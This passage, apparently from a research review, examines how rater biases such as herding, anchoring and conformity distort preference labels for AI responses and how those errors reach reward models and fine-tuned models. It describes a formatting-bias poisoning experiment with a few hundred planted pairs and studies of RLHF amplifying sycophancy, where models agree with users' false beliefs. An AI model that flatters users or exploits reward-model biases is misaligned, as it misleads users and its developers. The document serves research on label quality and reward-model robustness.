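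Most review sites collect only the influenced rating. Wang, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom*, proposed a model that separates social influence from a product's inherent value without needing an uninfluenced rating for comparison. They tested it by using a product's early ratings to predict how its ratings would accumulate over the long term. But a model can predict future ratings well without dividing them correctly into influence and value. If a hotel gets worse, for instance, low ratings will follow low ratings even if no guest reads the earlier reviews.

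Zhang, Xie and colleagues, in *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems*, corrected individual ratings using 42 million reviews from Amazon and TripAdvisor. In simplified form, their model is

rating = user's habit + quality as this user sees it + (user's susceptibility × influence of earlier ratings).

The influence of earlier ratings depends on how many there are and how far their average is from the user's own view. Zhang and colleagues estimated the shape of that relationship from the data. For Amazon films, users moved toward the average if it was between two stars below and one star above their own view, and away from it otherwise. If raters of AI responses behave the same way, a single value of m would be wrong for verdicts they find absurd.

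On five datasets, Zhang and colleagues' model predicted later ratings with 28% to 40% lower squared error than Wang, Wang and Wang's model. This is weak evidence about herding, because an ordinary recommendation model with no herding term also did better than Wang, Wang and Wang's model, which wasn't designed to correct single ratings. Zhang and colleagues' model had 3% to 13% lower error than the ordinary model. A more relevant test used ratings from people who had no earlier ratings to see. In that test, removing the estimated influence lowered the typical error by only 1% to 2%.

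Order matters in an unexpected way in Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*. They model each rating as a mixture:

P(rating) = g × (share of earlier ratings at that level) + (1 - g) × (share of people who truly hold that opinion).

Here g is the strength of herding. Its estimated value averaged 0.37 across 284 Amazon products and 0.42 across 111 hotels on TripAdvisor. These estimates would also reflect changes in a product or its customers, such as a hotel getting worse.

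Xie and colleagues prove that the average rating eventually reaches the true average as long as g stays below 1. Unlike the raters in a cascade, some users always report their own opinion. But the average can take a long time to converge. If g is 0.4 and the first rating is one point too high, the average of five ratings will be 0.42 points too high, compared with 0.20 if people rated independently. After 15 ratings, it will still be 0.22 points too high, compared with 0.07.

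Xie and colleagues give later ratings more weight. An early rating affects the average directly and again through the raters who copy it, so equal weights give it too much influence. They calculate that the new weights would speed up convergence by 41% on Amazon and 62% on TripAdvisor. These figures come from a mathematical bound on the error rather than a comparison with known quality, and they assume that the site also shows users the reweighted average.

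None of these methods transfers directly to preference labels. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, estimating the true opinions to within about 10% and g to within about 20% took thousands of ratings of one product. A pair of AI responses usually gets a handful of labels, so a developer would have to assume that influence works the same way across many pairs. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. It calls correction after the fact "very problematic," probably because the effects differ so much between users and items, and recommends preventing the bias during collection.

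### Errors shared by a group of raters

Raters can make the same mistake without copying anyone, for example because they had the same training. A model can allow for this with a term for each group's shared error:

logit P(choose A) = quality gap + shared error of the group.

If one group picks A 80% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time, the sums are 1.39 and 0.41. Without other information, the developer would estimate the gap to be near their average of 0.90. More labels from the same two groups would make each sum more precise but leave the gap uncertain. Labels from a third group would help estimate the gap. If all the raters belong to one group, the developer can't separate the gap from the shared error.

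*CARE* (2026) applies this idea to AI judges. It estimates the quality of each response together with hidden factors that sway several judges at once, then checks whether those factors are related to features such as length or style. In tests with 11 to 20 language models as judges, it combined their scores and preferences more accurately than methods such as majority voting. Human raters may share fewer errors than language models, so the gain might not carry over to human labels.

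*JABER* uses a shared-error model to decide when to stop checking a label. Each reviewer says whether an existing label is right, with

logit P(reviewer supports the label) = w + d if the label is right, and -w + d if it is wrong.

Here w measures how well reviewers can tell right from wrong, and d measures their shared bias toward the label. If w is 1 and d is 0, reviewers support a correct label 73% of the time. If w is still 1 but d is 2, they support a wrong label 73% of the time, because -w + d = -1 + 2 = 1. Asking more reviewers can't tell these two cases apart.

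A model that assumes reviewers judge independently would give the wrong label an almost 100% chance of being right. *JABER* allows for both explanations. If the label initially had a 70% chance of being right and the bias had a 30% chance of being present, the label's estimated chance of being right would level off at about 84%, however many reviewers supported it. To learn more, the developer has to collect labels in a way that the bias affects differently, such as by asking someone who hasn't seen the old label.

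Real judgments can come very close to this extreme. In a difficult part of LLMBar, a dataset that compares AI judges with human preferences, follow-up judgments supported correct labels 68.8% of the time and incorrect labels 68.5% of the time, so agreement was almost no evidence that a label was correct.

*JABER*'s argument is stronger than its measured gains. In simulations with a heavy penalty for mistakes, it accepted a wrong label in 4% to 10% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for a version that assumed independence. When the penalty was lighter, it sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that version, because it was minimizing the combined penalty for checking and errors. The simulated data also followed the model's assumptions.

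In a test with AI judges on 40 factual claims, the researchers planted misleading background information to create a shared bias. *JABER* made no errors and the independent version made one. The independent version spent less on checking, but the penalty for that error made its total cost higher. On another dataset, switching labels selectively lowered the error rate by 0.7 percentage points relative to a majority vote, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.1 to 2.4. *JABER*'s main experiments used only simulated or AI judges and included no direct comparison with Dawid-Skene.

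### Reweighting by who answered and who saw what

Another approach uses inverse propensity weighting, a method from causal inference. When some labels were more likely than others to end up in a dataset, the analyst divides each label's weight by its probability of being included. Ueda and colleagues apply this to how often raters answer. Labels from a rater expected to answer every item get a weight of 1, and labels from a rater expected to answer 10% of items get a weight of 10.

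They added these weights to a majority vote, to Dawid-Skene and to a related model that also estimates each item's difficulty. The table shows the results for the sentence task with the best of three settings for the weights.

| Labels per item | Majority vote | With weights | Dawid-Skene | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 80.9% | 75.7% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
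| 8 | 89.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |

Choosing the best setting afterwards makes the weighted methods look slightly better than they are. The weights help when the most active raters are the least accurate, as in this task and one about the order of events. In two other datasets, activity and accuracy were almost unrelated, and the weights made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. A developer needs to know some of the correct answers to tell beforehand which case applies.

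Ueda and colleagues also added simulated colluders, who all gave the same random label to each item. Dawid-Skene's accuracy fell sharply as the number of colluders grew, and the weights made it more robust. But these colluders answered every item, so they got low weights for being active, not for agreeing with one another. A real rater who copies others on a few items would get a high weight.

For conformity, the relevant probability is the chance that a rater saw no peer labels. Suppose a developer collects equally many labels on easy and hard pairs, and hides peer labels from 80% of raters on easy pairs and 20% on hard ones. Without influence, raters would pick the longer response 50% of the time on easy pairs and 70% on hard ones, or 60% overall. Using only the labels from raters who saw no peer labels would give 54%, because most of those labels are on easy pairs. Weighting those labels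 by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 on easy pairs and 1 / 0.2 = 5 on hard pairs restores the 60%.

This avoids having to model how people respond to a visible vote, but it discards every label from raters who saw one. The unequal weights also add noise, so 100 independent labels in this example are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. If every rater saw peer labels on the hard pairs, the probability of getting an independent label on those pairs would be zero, and no weight could make up for the missing labels. Ueda and colleagues tested weights that correct for which raters answered, but did not test weights that correct for which raters saw peer labels.

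### When agreement cannot reveal copying

If every rater saw the same vote for A and 80% of them chose A, the quality gap between A and B and the conformity effect m add up to about 1.4 in log-odds. A could be better by 1.4 with no conformity, or by 0.4 if m is 1. B could even be better by 0.6 if m is 2. As in Manski's reflection problem, collecting more labels of the same kind would not separate the quality gap from m.

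The same problem affects agreement across many pairs. If each second rater sees the first rater's label and matches it 75% of the time, both might be judging independently with about 85% accuracy, or both might be 70% accurate, with the second rater copying the first in about 40% of cases. Hiding the first label would help distinguish these two cases, because agreement would stay at 75% in the first and fall to 58% in the second. About 60 pairs would give the developer an 80% chance of telling them apart, if the pairs are equally difficult.

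*When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) studied herding in beer ratings, where hiding each product's first ten ratings would keep those ratings independent. Preference labels need far fewer hidden votes, since most pairs never get ten votes.

Raters can coordinate even when they can't see each other's labels. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, describe teaching assistants who grade the same exams separately and expect a reward for agreeing. If they think the others favor neat handwriting, each has a reason to favor it too. A developer who scores raters with Dawid-Skene and dismisses those with low scores creates a similar incentive. Raters may choose the longer response because they expect everyone else to.

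Della Penna and Reid prove that a method that relies only on agreement can't distinguish honest, well-informed raters from raters who all report a shared prejudice that happens to produce the same pattern of labels, because the data are identical. A few test questions with known answers solve the problem, because raters who follow the prejudice will get some of them wrong. But this fix isn't available for judgments with no known answer, such as which of two good poems is better.

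### Treating real consensus as conformity

A correction can also do harm when raters agree for good reasons. If one response contains an obvious error, everyone may reject it whether or not they can see the other votes. After three votes for A, a developer who assumes that m is 1 when it is 0 will estimate the chance that A is better at 86% instead of 93%. After one vote for each response, the same mistake gives A a 41% chance instead of 50%. The correction also gives extra weight to a random click if the dissenting rater was careless.

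Models that allow for shared rater errors have difficulty separating quality from bias, because both can make raters agree. If *CARE* finds a hidden factor related to length, judges may be favoring long answers unfairly, or the longer answers may be more complete. Statistics can identify the factor, but the developer has to decide whether to count it as part of latent quality.

Dawid-Skene has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that every pair has one true label. In a set of pairs that each contain a detailed response and a brief one, 70% of raters might always prefer the detailed response and 30% always the brief one. The model will then treat the majority's taste as the truth and the minority as always wrong, so it will count each minority vote for a brief response as further evidence for the detailed one.

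## Do the distortions reach the reward model and the fine-tuned model?

A distorted preference label matters to users only if it changes what the fine-tuned model writes. That depends mostly on whether the error is related to the text of the responses, because that text is all the reward model takes as input. The reward model can learn an error that usually favors long answers, but not one that depends on which pair the rater saw a minute earlier.

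Errors unrelated to the text are the simpler case. If raters prefer A with probability p, and accidents such as misplaced clicks flip each label with probability e, the share of labels for A becomes

p(1 - 2e) + e.

With an e of 10%, a 75% preference becomes 70%, and the gap that a reward model would learn falls from 1.10 to 0.85. A 95% preference becomes 86%, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. The better response still ranks higher as long as e is below 50%. To detect a slight preference as reliably as when e is zero, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels when e is 10%, and about 6 times as many when e is 30%.

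Collecting more labels doesn't reduce an error that is correlated with a feature of the text, such as length. Suppose raters see earlier votes, and those votes add 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. Raters then pick the longer of two equally good responses 62% of the time. The votes aren't an input to the reward model, so it can match these labels only by scoring longer responses 0.5 higher. A shorter response that is better by 0.4 would then score 0.1 lower than the longer one.

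Anchoring does little harm when pairs are shown in random order, because its effects mostly average out. Even in a fixed order, the previous pair is usually unrelated to the length or tone of the current responses, so a reward model trained on thousands of pairs has little pattern to learn. Stickiness mostly repeats any error in the first label. Conformity is the most likely of the three to correlate with features of the responses, because the people who vote first may have similar tastes.

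When labels record the strength of a preference, exaggerated strengths can also distort training. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a training method from HelpSteer2 that multiplies the loss by 3 for the strongest preferences and by 1 for the weakest. If a rater's previous "much better" pulls a slight preference up to the top of the scale, that label counts three times as much as it should. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the cutoffs between strength levels from the data. These cutoffs could adjust if all raters exaggerated equally, but not if raters exaggerated only after a strong preference.

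### What happens when a researcher flips the labels

Wu, who found that raters rarely object when a website misreports their choice, also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and trained two reward models on each version, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Both are smaller than the reward models companies typically use, which have 7 billion parameters or more.

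Wu then scored 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, and the average reward margin is how much higher it scores on average. According to curves Wu fitted to the results, the margin halves when 16.3% of training labels are flipped for DeBERTa and when 32.6% are flipped for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. The figures in the table appear to be for DeBERTa.

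| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked in the opposite order from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

The formula above predicts that accuracy will hold steady while the margin shrinks, since random flips narrow the gaps between scores without changing their order. Wu presents the steady accuracy as a warning, because a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the damage, but a smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. Dividing every score by two would halve the margin without changing which response best-of-N picks.

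The reversed pairs are better evidence of damage. With 10% of labels flipped, 11.3% of pairs changed order but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals probably weren't caused by the flipped labels, because two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree about close pairs.

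The halfway points are less precise than they look. If a reward model fitted the labels exactly, its margin would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, because 1 - 2e is 0.5 at 25%. Gemma's margin halved at a higher rate, so the formula only roughly describes real training. Wu also tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's halfway point depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

Wu argues that models trained on noisier labels rely more on length. The paper's main text reports that the correlation between length and score "grows" from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels flipped. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the score differences, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks. The appendix gives Pearson correlations of 0.16, 0.22, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.15 for the five flip rates, so on that measure reliance on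 length peaks when 30% of labels are flipped and then falls back to about its starting level.

The rise up to 30% is still interesting because length is easy to learn, so a preference for it may survive noise that hides subtler differences in quality. For the model trained on pure noise, the rank correlation between score and length is 0.39, so length accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranks. Wu overstates this by describing the scores as "ordered by length."

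### How many labels are wrong already?

Wu's flips added to any errors already in the data, and estimates of those errors vary widely. Wu puts them at 10% to 15% of labels, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. That seems low, because if researchers and raters were equally reliable, 63% agreement would mean that each chose the less popular answer about 25% of the time. The people in Wu's experiment matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

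*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the error rate in the same dataset at 39%. Random errors can't explain a rate that high. If 39% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them, but Wu's model trained on the original labels matched about 67%.

These estimates probably differ so much because they count honest disagreement as error. None of them shows how many labels changed because of anchoring, stickiness or conformity.

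### Wrong labels on close pairs

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also argues that errors concentrate on ambiguous prompts, where raters disagree more. This would fit the evidence from umpires, whose previous call affected the next one most on close pitches. Wu tested whether it matters which pairs have the wrong labels by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest.

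Flipping the labels on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs in the opposite order from the clean model, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Flipping the labels on clear pairs reversed only 23% and left the signal largely intact. Wu concludes that errors on close pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones.

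This is the opposite of what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If raters prefer one response 55% of the time, flipping every label lowers that to 45% and moves the reward gap only from 0.2 to -0.2. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the gap moves from 2.2 to -2.2. Wrong labels on clear pairs also have the most influence under the loss function.

Some pairs may have had small margins because the model hadn't learned to tell the responses apart, even though raters agreed about them. Reversing those labels would do real harm. But this wouldn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs had so little effect. Wu also doesn't describe how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated. Developers should wait for a replication before relying on this result.

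Raters' distortions would also differ from Wu's flips, which reversed every label in the selected group. When a rater is evenly split, a visible vote with an m of 1 raises the chance of picking the response it favors from 50% to 73%. These shifts add noise if the votes favor a different kind of response on each pair, but if they usually favor the same kind, the reward model can learn the pattern from close pairs, where raters are easiest to sway.

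### Do worse reward models pick worse responses?

Wu used best-of-N to test this. An AI model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the response each reward model scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Wu then scored the selected responses with the reward model trained on unflipped labels.

The response chosen by the clean reward model scored 0.335 higher than a random one. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and reached zero when half of the labels were flipped. Every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

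The zero gain is expected, since labels flipped half of the time contain no information about quality. The decline at lower flip rates is more informative, but the evidence is limited because the clean reward model was both one of the models compared and the only judge. Any departure from its preferences counted as a loss. If its training labels had led it to overvalue long answers, a reward model without that flaw would have looked worse. No person compared the chosen responses. Wu also didn't fine-tune a model on the corrupted rewards, and lists that as future work.

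Most research on noisy preference labels simulates errors by flipping a fixed share of pairs at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls a "standard protocol." Wu cites earlier work in which reward models tolerated random flip rates of up to about 30% to 40%. Those results are reassuring about careless clicks but provide little evidence about the effects of conformity.

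### A few hundred biased labels

The best evidence on errors tied to a feature comes from a study of formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with up to 71,600 preference pairs and removed every response that contained a list or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, and always labeled the formatted response as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs of this kind for each format.

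| Biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% in the last row is at most about 500 pairs. So few labels had such a large effect partly because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, lists also appear in bad responses that lose, and those labels would counteract this effect.

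The percentages don't show how large the bonus for formatting was. Since the two versions had the same content, the formatted one would win as often with a bonus of 0.05 as with a bonus of 2, if the bonus applied every time. The biased labels were also unanimous. If visible votes added 0.5 on the logit scale, the labels would split 62 to 38, and it would take about 2,000 pairs to produce the same surplus of labels for lists as 500 unanimous ones.

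Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the bonus affected the responses users would see. In best-of-N sampling with a reward model biased toward both formats, increasing N from 1 to 256 raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The reward model without added pairs also favored both formats, though generally less.

They also fine-tuned models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses instead of using reinforcement learning. The reward model chose the better response in each pair. Fine-tuning increased the use of formatting with all four reward models, and the increase was generally larger when the reward model had been trained on biased pairs. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a small, consistent labeling error can reach a fine-tuned model.

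Another experiment started with a model that rarely used bold text. In iterative DPO, the system generates new responses after each round of training, and the reward model labels those too. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, also scores new responses during training.

| Training with the biased reward model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
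| DPO on one fixed set of responses | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Methods that keep generating new responses gave the system more chances to find what the reward model scored highly. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of the added pairs. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues list a model that another team trained from the same starting point with a different reward model and no deliberately biased pairs. It used bold text in 41.5% of responses and lists in 48.7%. Ordinary preference data can evidently lead to as much formatting as this attack did.

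### Patterns in ordinary labels

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had a structured format such as a list, that response was labeled "chosen" 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labeled "chosen" 54.4% of the time.

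They then tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, on pairs of responses that an AI model had rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. Part of the increase from the 65.5% preference comes from how the two figures are calculated, so the whole increase can't be attributed to training. A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference exactly would add 0.64 to the structured response's score. If the responses were otherwise equal, it would score the structured one higher every time.

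The reward models' preference for jargon is stronger evidence of a problem than their preference for structure, which people apparently share. The models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with about 15% of the structure pairs. Even so, this study can't show that raters' distortions caused either preference. A rater may choose a structured answer because it's clearer, because the rater is in a hurry, or because other people voted for it.

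Cleaning the data can also create the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on correct math answers averaging about 170 words and on wordier versions averaging about 480. An older model favored the long versions. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length, penalized the long versions so much that they more often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. A developer who corrects labels for a bias toward long answers therefore needs to check that the correction hasn't created a bias against them.

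### From real raters to trained models

The experiments with flipped and biased pairs used artificial errors, but an older experiment tested how real differences in raters' labels affected trained models. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a screen for labeling tweets. Some saw the questions about hate speech and offensive language together, and others saw them separately, in different orders. Beck and colleagues later used the same labeling project to study how labels changed over a session.

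The screen affected the labels. Across versions, the share of tweets labeled offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share labeled hate speech from 26.8% to 33.5%. Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version to classify tweets. They tested all the models on the combined labels from every version. Accuracy for offensive language, measured as the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. The model trained on labels from the single-screen version did worst.

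The models differed less than the labels did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the most common hate-speech labels from any two versions agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, while the predictions of the matching models agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement, as expected if some of the disagreement was random. Models also did no better on labels from their own version than on those from other versions, which suggests they learned little that was specific to one screen.

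It is uncertain how much of the remaining disagreement between models comes from the screen, because two models trained on labels from different raters using the same screen would also disagree somewhat, and that comparison is missing. The models were classifiers rather than reward models, and the experiment varied the layout and order of the questions, not the previous answer or other people's labels.

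Replacing people with AI raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven AI models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task and found that the labels were reliable but sensitive to the task's design.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

Fine-tuning can make a modest bias in the reward model much more visible. In theory, a system that has fully adapted to its reward model, with a penalty for straying from its starting point, multiplies the probability of each response by

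exp(reward / penalty),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Consider two equally good responses that the system was equally likely to give at first. If the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher, the table shows how often the system will choose it over the shorter one.

| Strength of the penalty | How often the system gives the longer response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
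| 0.25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

At a penalty of 1, the system favors length as much as the raters did. At lower penalties, it turns their 62% preference into a nearly total one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to argue that the effects of stress on raters could grow during fine-tuning. With a penalty of 0.1, their illustrative shift of 0.12 in the reward gap would turn an even choice into a 77 to 23 split. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the size of this effect in a real system.

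The formula also shows why random errors are easier to correct than systematic ones. If random errors halve every reward gap, the effect is the same as doubling the penalty, and a developer can undo it by halving the penalty. But no setting of the penalty removes a preference for length while keeping the preference for quality.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula to study systems that agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that fine-tuning increases a behavior when responses with that behavior have a higher average value of exp(reward / penalty). The result holds for any behavior, including writing long responses or using a format that early voters like.

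The increase depends on how common the behavior was beforehand. In the length example with a penalty of 1, a system that gave the longer kind of response 50% of the time would give it 62% of the time afterward, while one that gave it 1% of the time would reach only 1.6%. In this idealized model, a behavior the system never showed can't appear.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out which bias in the labels produces a biased reward. For every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing response into log-odds, then average over all pairings. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward model will score agreeing responses higher on average.

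Counting how often the agreeing response wins can wrongly predict what the reward model will favor. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The agreeing response usually wins, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model would favor correction. A developer checking for conformity should therefore look at how strongly votes influence raters as well as how often.

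Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

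This confirms that optimization follows the reward model in either direction, which is almost guaranteed when best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response. The experiment doesn't show where the bias came from, because Shapira and colleagues measured reward models, not raters. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer agreement.

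### Which links have been tested?

No published study appears to have measured anchoring, stickiness or conformity in raters of AI responses and then followed their labels through to a fine-tuned model. Existing studies cover separate parts of that process.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A rater's history or visible votes change preference labels on AI responses | Inferred from other tasks |
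| Changed labels change a trained model | Tested with invented errors in reward models, and with real differences between raters' screens in tweet classifiers |
| A changed reward model changes which response best-of-N picks | Tested for random flips and formatting |
| A changed reward model changes the fine-tuned model | Tested for formatting |
| A measured distortion in raters changes the fine-tuned model | Not tested |

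The later steps are fairly secure. If labels consistently favor a visible feature, a reward model can learn to favor it, and fine-tuning can exaggerate it. The first step is the weakest, because it is unknown how much stickiness, anchoring and conformity distort preference labels, and the effects on both models depend on that amount.

Developers have already trained reward models on some labels that are open to conformity. Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of 700,000 preference pairs, used to train several strong open reward models, that includes the Stanford data built from Reddit votes. One reward model trained on the collection scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list higher in 68.5%. Nobody can say whether herding contributed, because there is no matching set of votes from people who couldn't see the scores.

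## What should be done with corrected labels, and when is better collection the wiser choice?

A correction produces a number, such as a 60% chance that raters would prefer response A if they couldn't see anyone else's vote. The developer can train the reward model on that number, use it to weight each label, or use it to decide which labels to drop. The developer can also keep the labels and change the loss to allow for a known error rate. Researchers designed most of these methods for errors that don't depend on a rater's history.

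### Soft labels and noise-corrected losses

A soft label replaces the recorded choice with a probability. If q is the corrected probability that a rater would choose A, the loss is

-q log sigmoid(r_A - r_B) - (1 - q) log sigmoid(r_B - r_A).

When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary loss. If q is 0.6, the loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's, so the reward model can learn a slight preference from a single pair.

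A soft label has to be the probability that a fresh rater would choose A, not the probability that A is better. In the earlier example, three independent votes from raters who are each right 70% of the time made it 93% likely that A was better, but a fourth such rater would choose A only 67% of the time. Using 0.93 instead of 0.67 as the soft label would train the reward model toward a reward gap of 2.6 instead of 0.7.

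Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss instead of the labels. If accidents flip a known share e of all labels, their loss is

[(1 - e) × L(label) - e × L(opposite label)] / (1 - 2e),

where L is the ordinary loss. They developed it for DPO, but it also works for reward models. The table shows the loss for one pair when the reward model puts A ahead by 2 and e is 10%. The soft label gives 90% to the recorded choice and 10% to the other.

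| Recorded label | Ordinary loss | Soft label | Noise-corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.33 | -0.12 |
| B | 2.13 | 1.93 | 2.38 |

If the rater meant to choose A, the label will be A 90% of the time and B 10%. The noise-corrected loss then averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without accidents. The corrected loss is negative when the label is A, which offsets the excessive loss when an accident turns the label into B.

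The two methods can produce quite different reward gaps. In the earlier example, accidentally flipping 10% of labels turned a 75% preference for A into 70% and shrank the learned gap from 1.10 to 0.85. The noise-corrected loss restores the gap to 1.10, but the 90-to-10 soft label shrinks it further, to 0.66, because it adds uncertainty to labels that are already too noisy.

A soft label works better if it also uses what the developer knows about the pair. Given the 75% preference for A, a label for A has a 96% chance of being what the rater meant, and a label for B has a 75% chance. Soft labels with those probabilities average to the correct 75% preference for A.

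The noise-corrected loss removes the average error but increases variation. If e were 40%, the two values in the last column would be -3.9 and 6.1. With one label per pair, the reward model may also overfit. A label for A loses influence under the ordinary loss as A's lead grows, but under the corrected loss its influence never falls to zero, so a reward model that memorizes its training pairs could keep increasing that lead.

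Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label has the same chance, e, of being flipped and that the developer knows e. In practice, they suggest choosing e by cross-validation, testing several values on labels held out from training. Cross-validation can't reveal an error that the held-out labels share. If visible votes favored long answers throughout the dataset, the best-scoring value of e would be the one that best reproduced that preference.

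### Flip rates that depend on the text

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the earlier formula for accidental flips, p(1 - 2e) + e, but with a separate flip rate e for each pair. They estimate e from response lengths, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the reward margin. If e is above 50%, training can treat the recorded label as reversed.

They tested this by flipping labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4, using a rule based on text features. With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained with ordinary DPO ranked 52% of clean test pairs correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues' loss reached 48%, slightly worse than guessing, because the flips weren't random. Xu and colleagues' method reached 71%.

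That result probably overstates how well the method would correct human errors. The simulation flipped every pair whose score on a formula passed a cutoff, and the correction used a formula of the same type. Once the correction finds such a rule, it can reverse the flipped labels, which may be why its accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% flipped, when it was 67%. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. On the data without added flips, the method was 73% accurate, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO, but when another AI model compared responses from the two fine-tuned models, they did about equally well.

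The formula also has an identification problem. If 70% of raters prefer A and 10% of labels flip, 66% of the labels will favor A, but the same happens if 30% prefer A and 90% of labels flip. Xu and colleagues train the flip model early, before the main model can memorize errors, but to prove that the flip rates converge, they assume that the preferences are already right.

Adding the rater's history to the list of features wouldn't be enough to correct conformity. In the earlier example, a visible vote for B cut A's share from 60% to 35%. A flip rate can't produce that change, because even flipping every label would only reduce A's share to 40%. Flips move labels in both directions, while a visible vote for B pushes them only toward B. Anchoring and stickiness pose the same problem, so a correction for history needs directional terms, such as those in the rater equation.

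### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge which labels look biased. They multiply the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a rationality parameter, β, which plays the same role as s in the earlier model of how sharply raters tell good responses from bad ones. Standard training uses the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each one:

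β = sigmoid(steepness × (cutoff - D)),

where D is the judge's estimate of the chance that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. With a steepness of 10 and a cutoff of 0.5, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and a label with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on questions that tend to mislead people but have known answers. One asks whether a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first must be at least as likely, but most people choose the second. For each question, they simulated three biased labels and one correct one.

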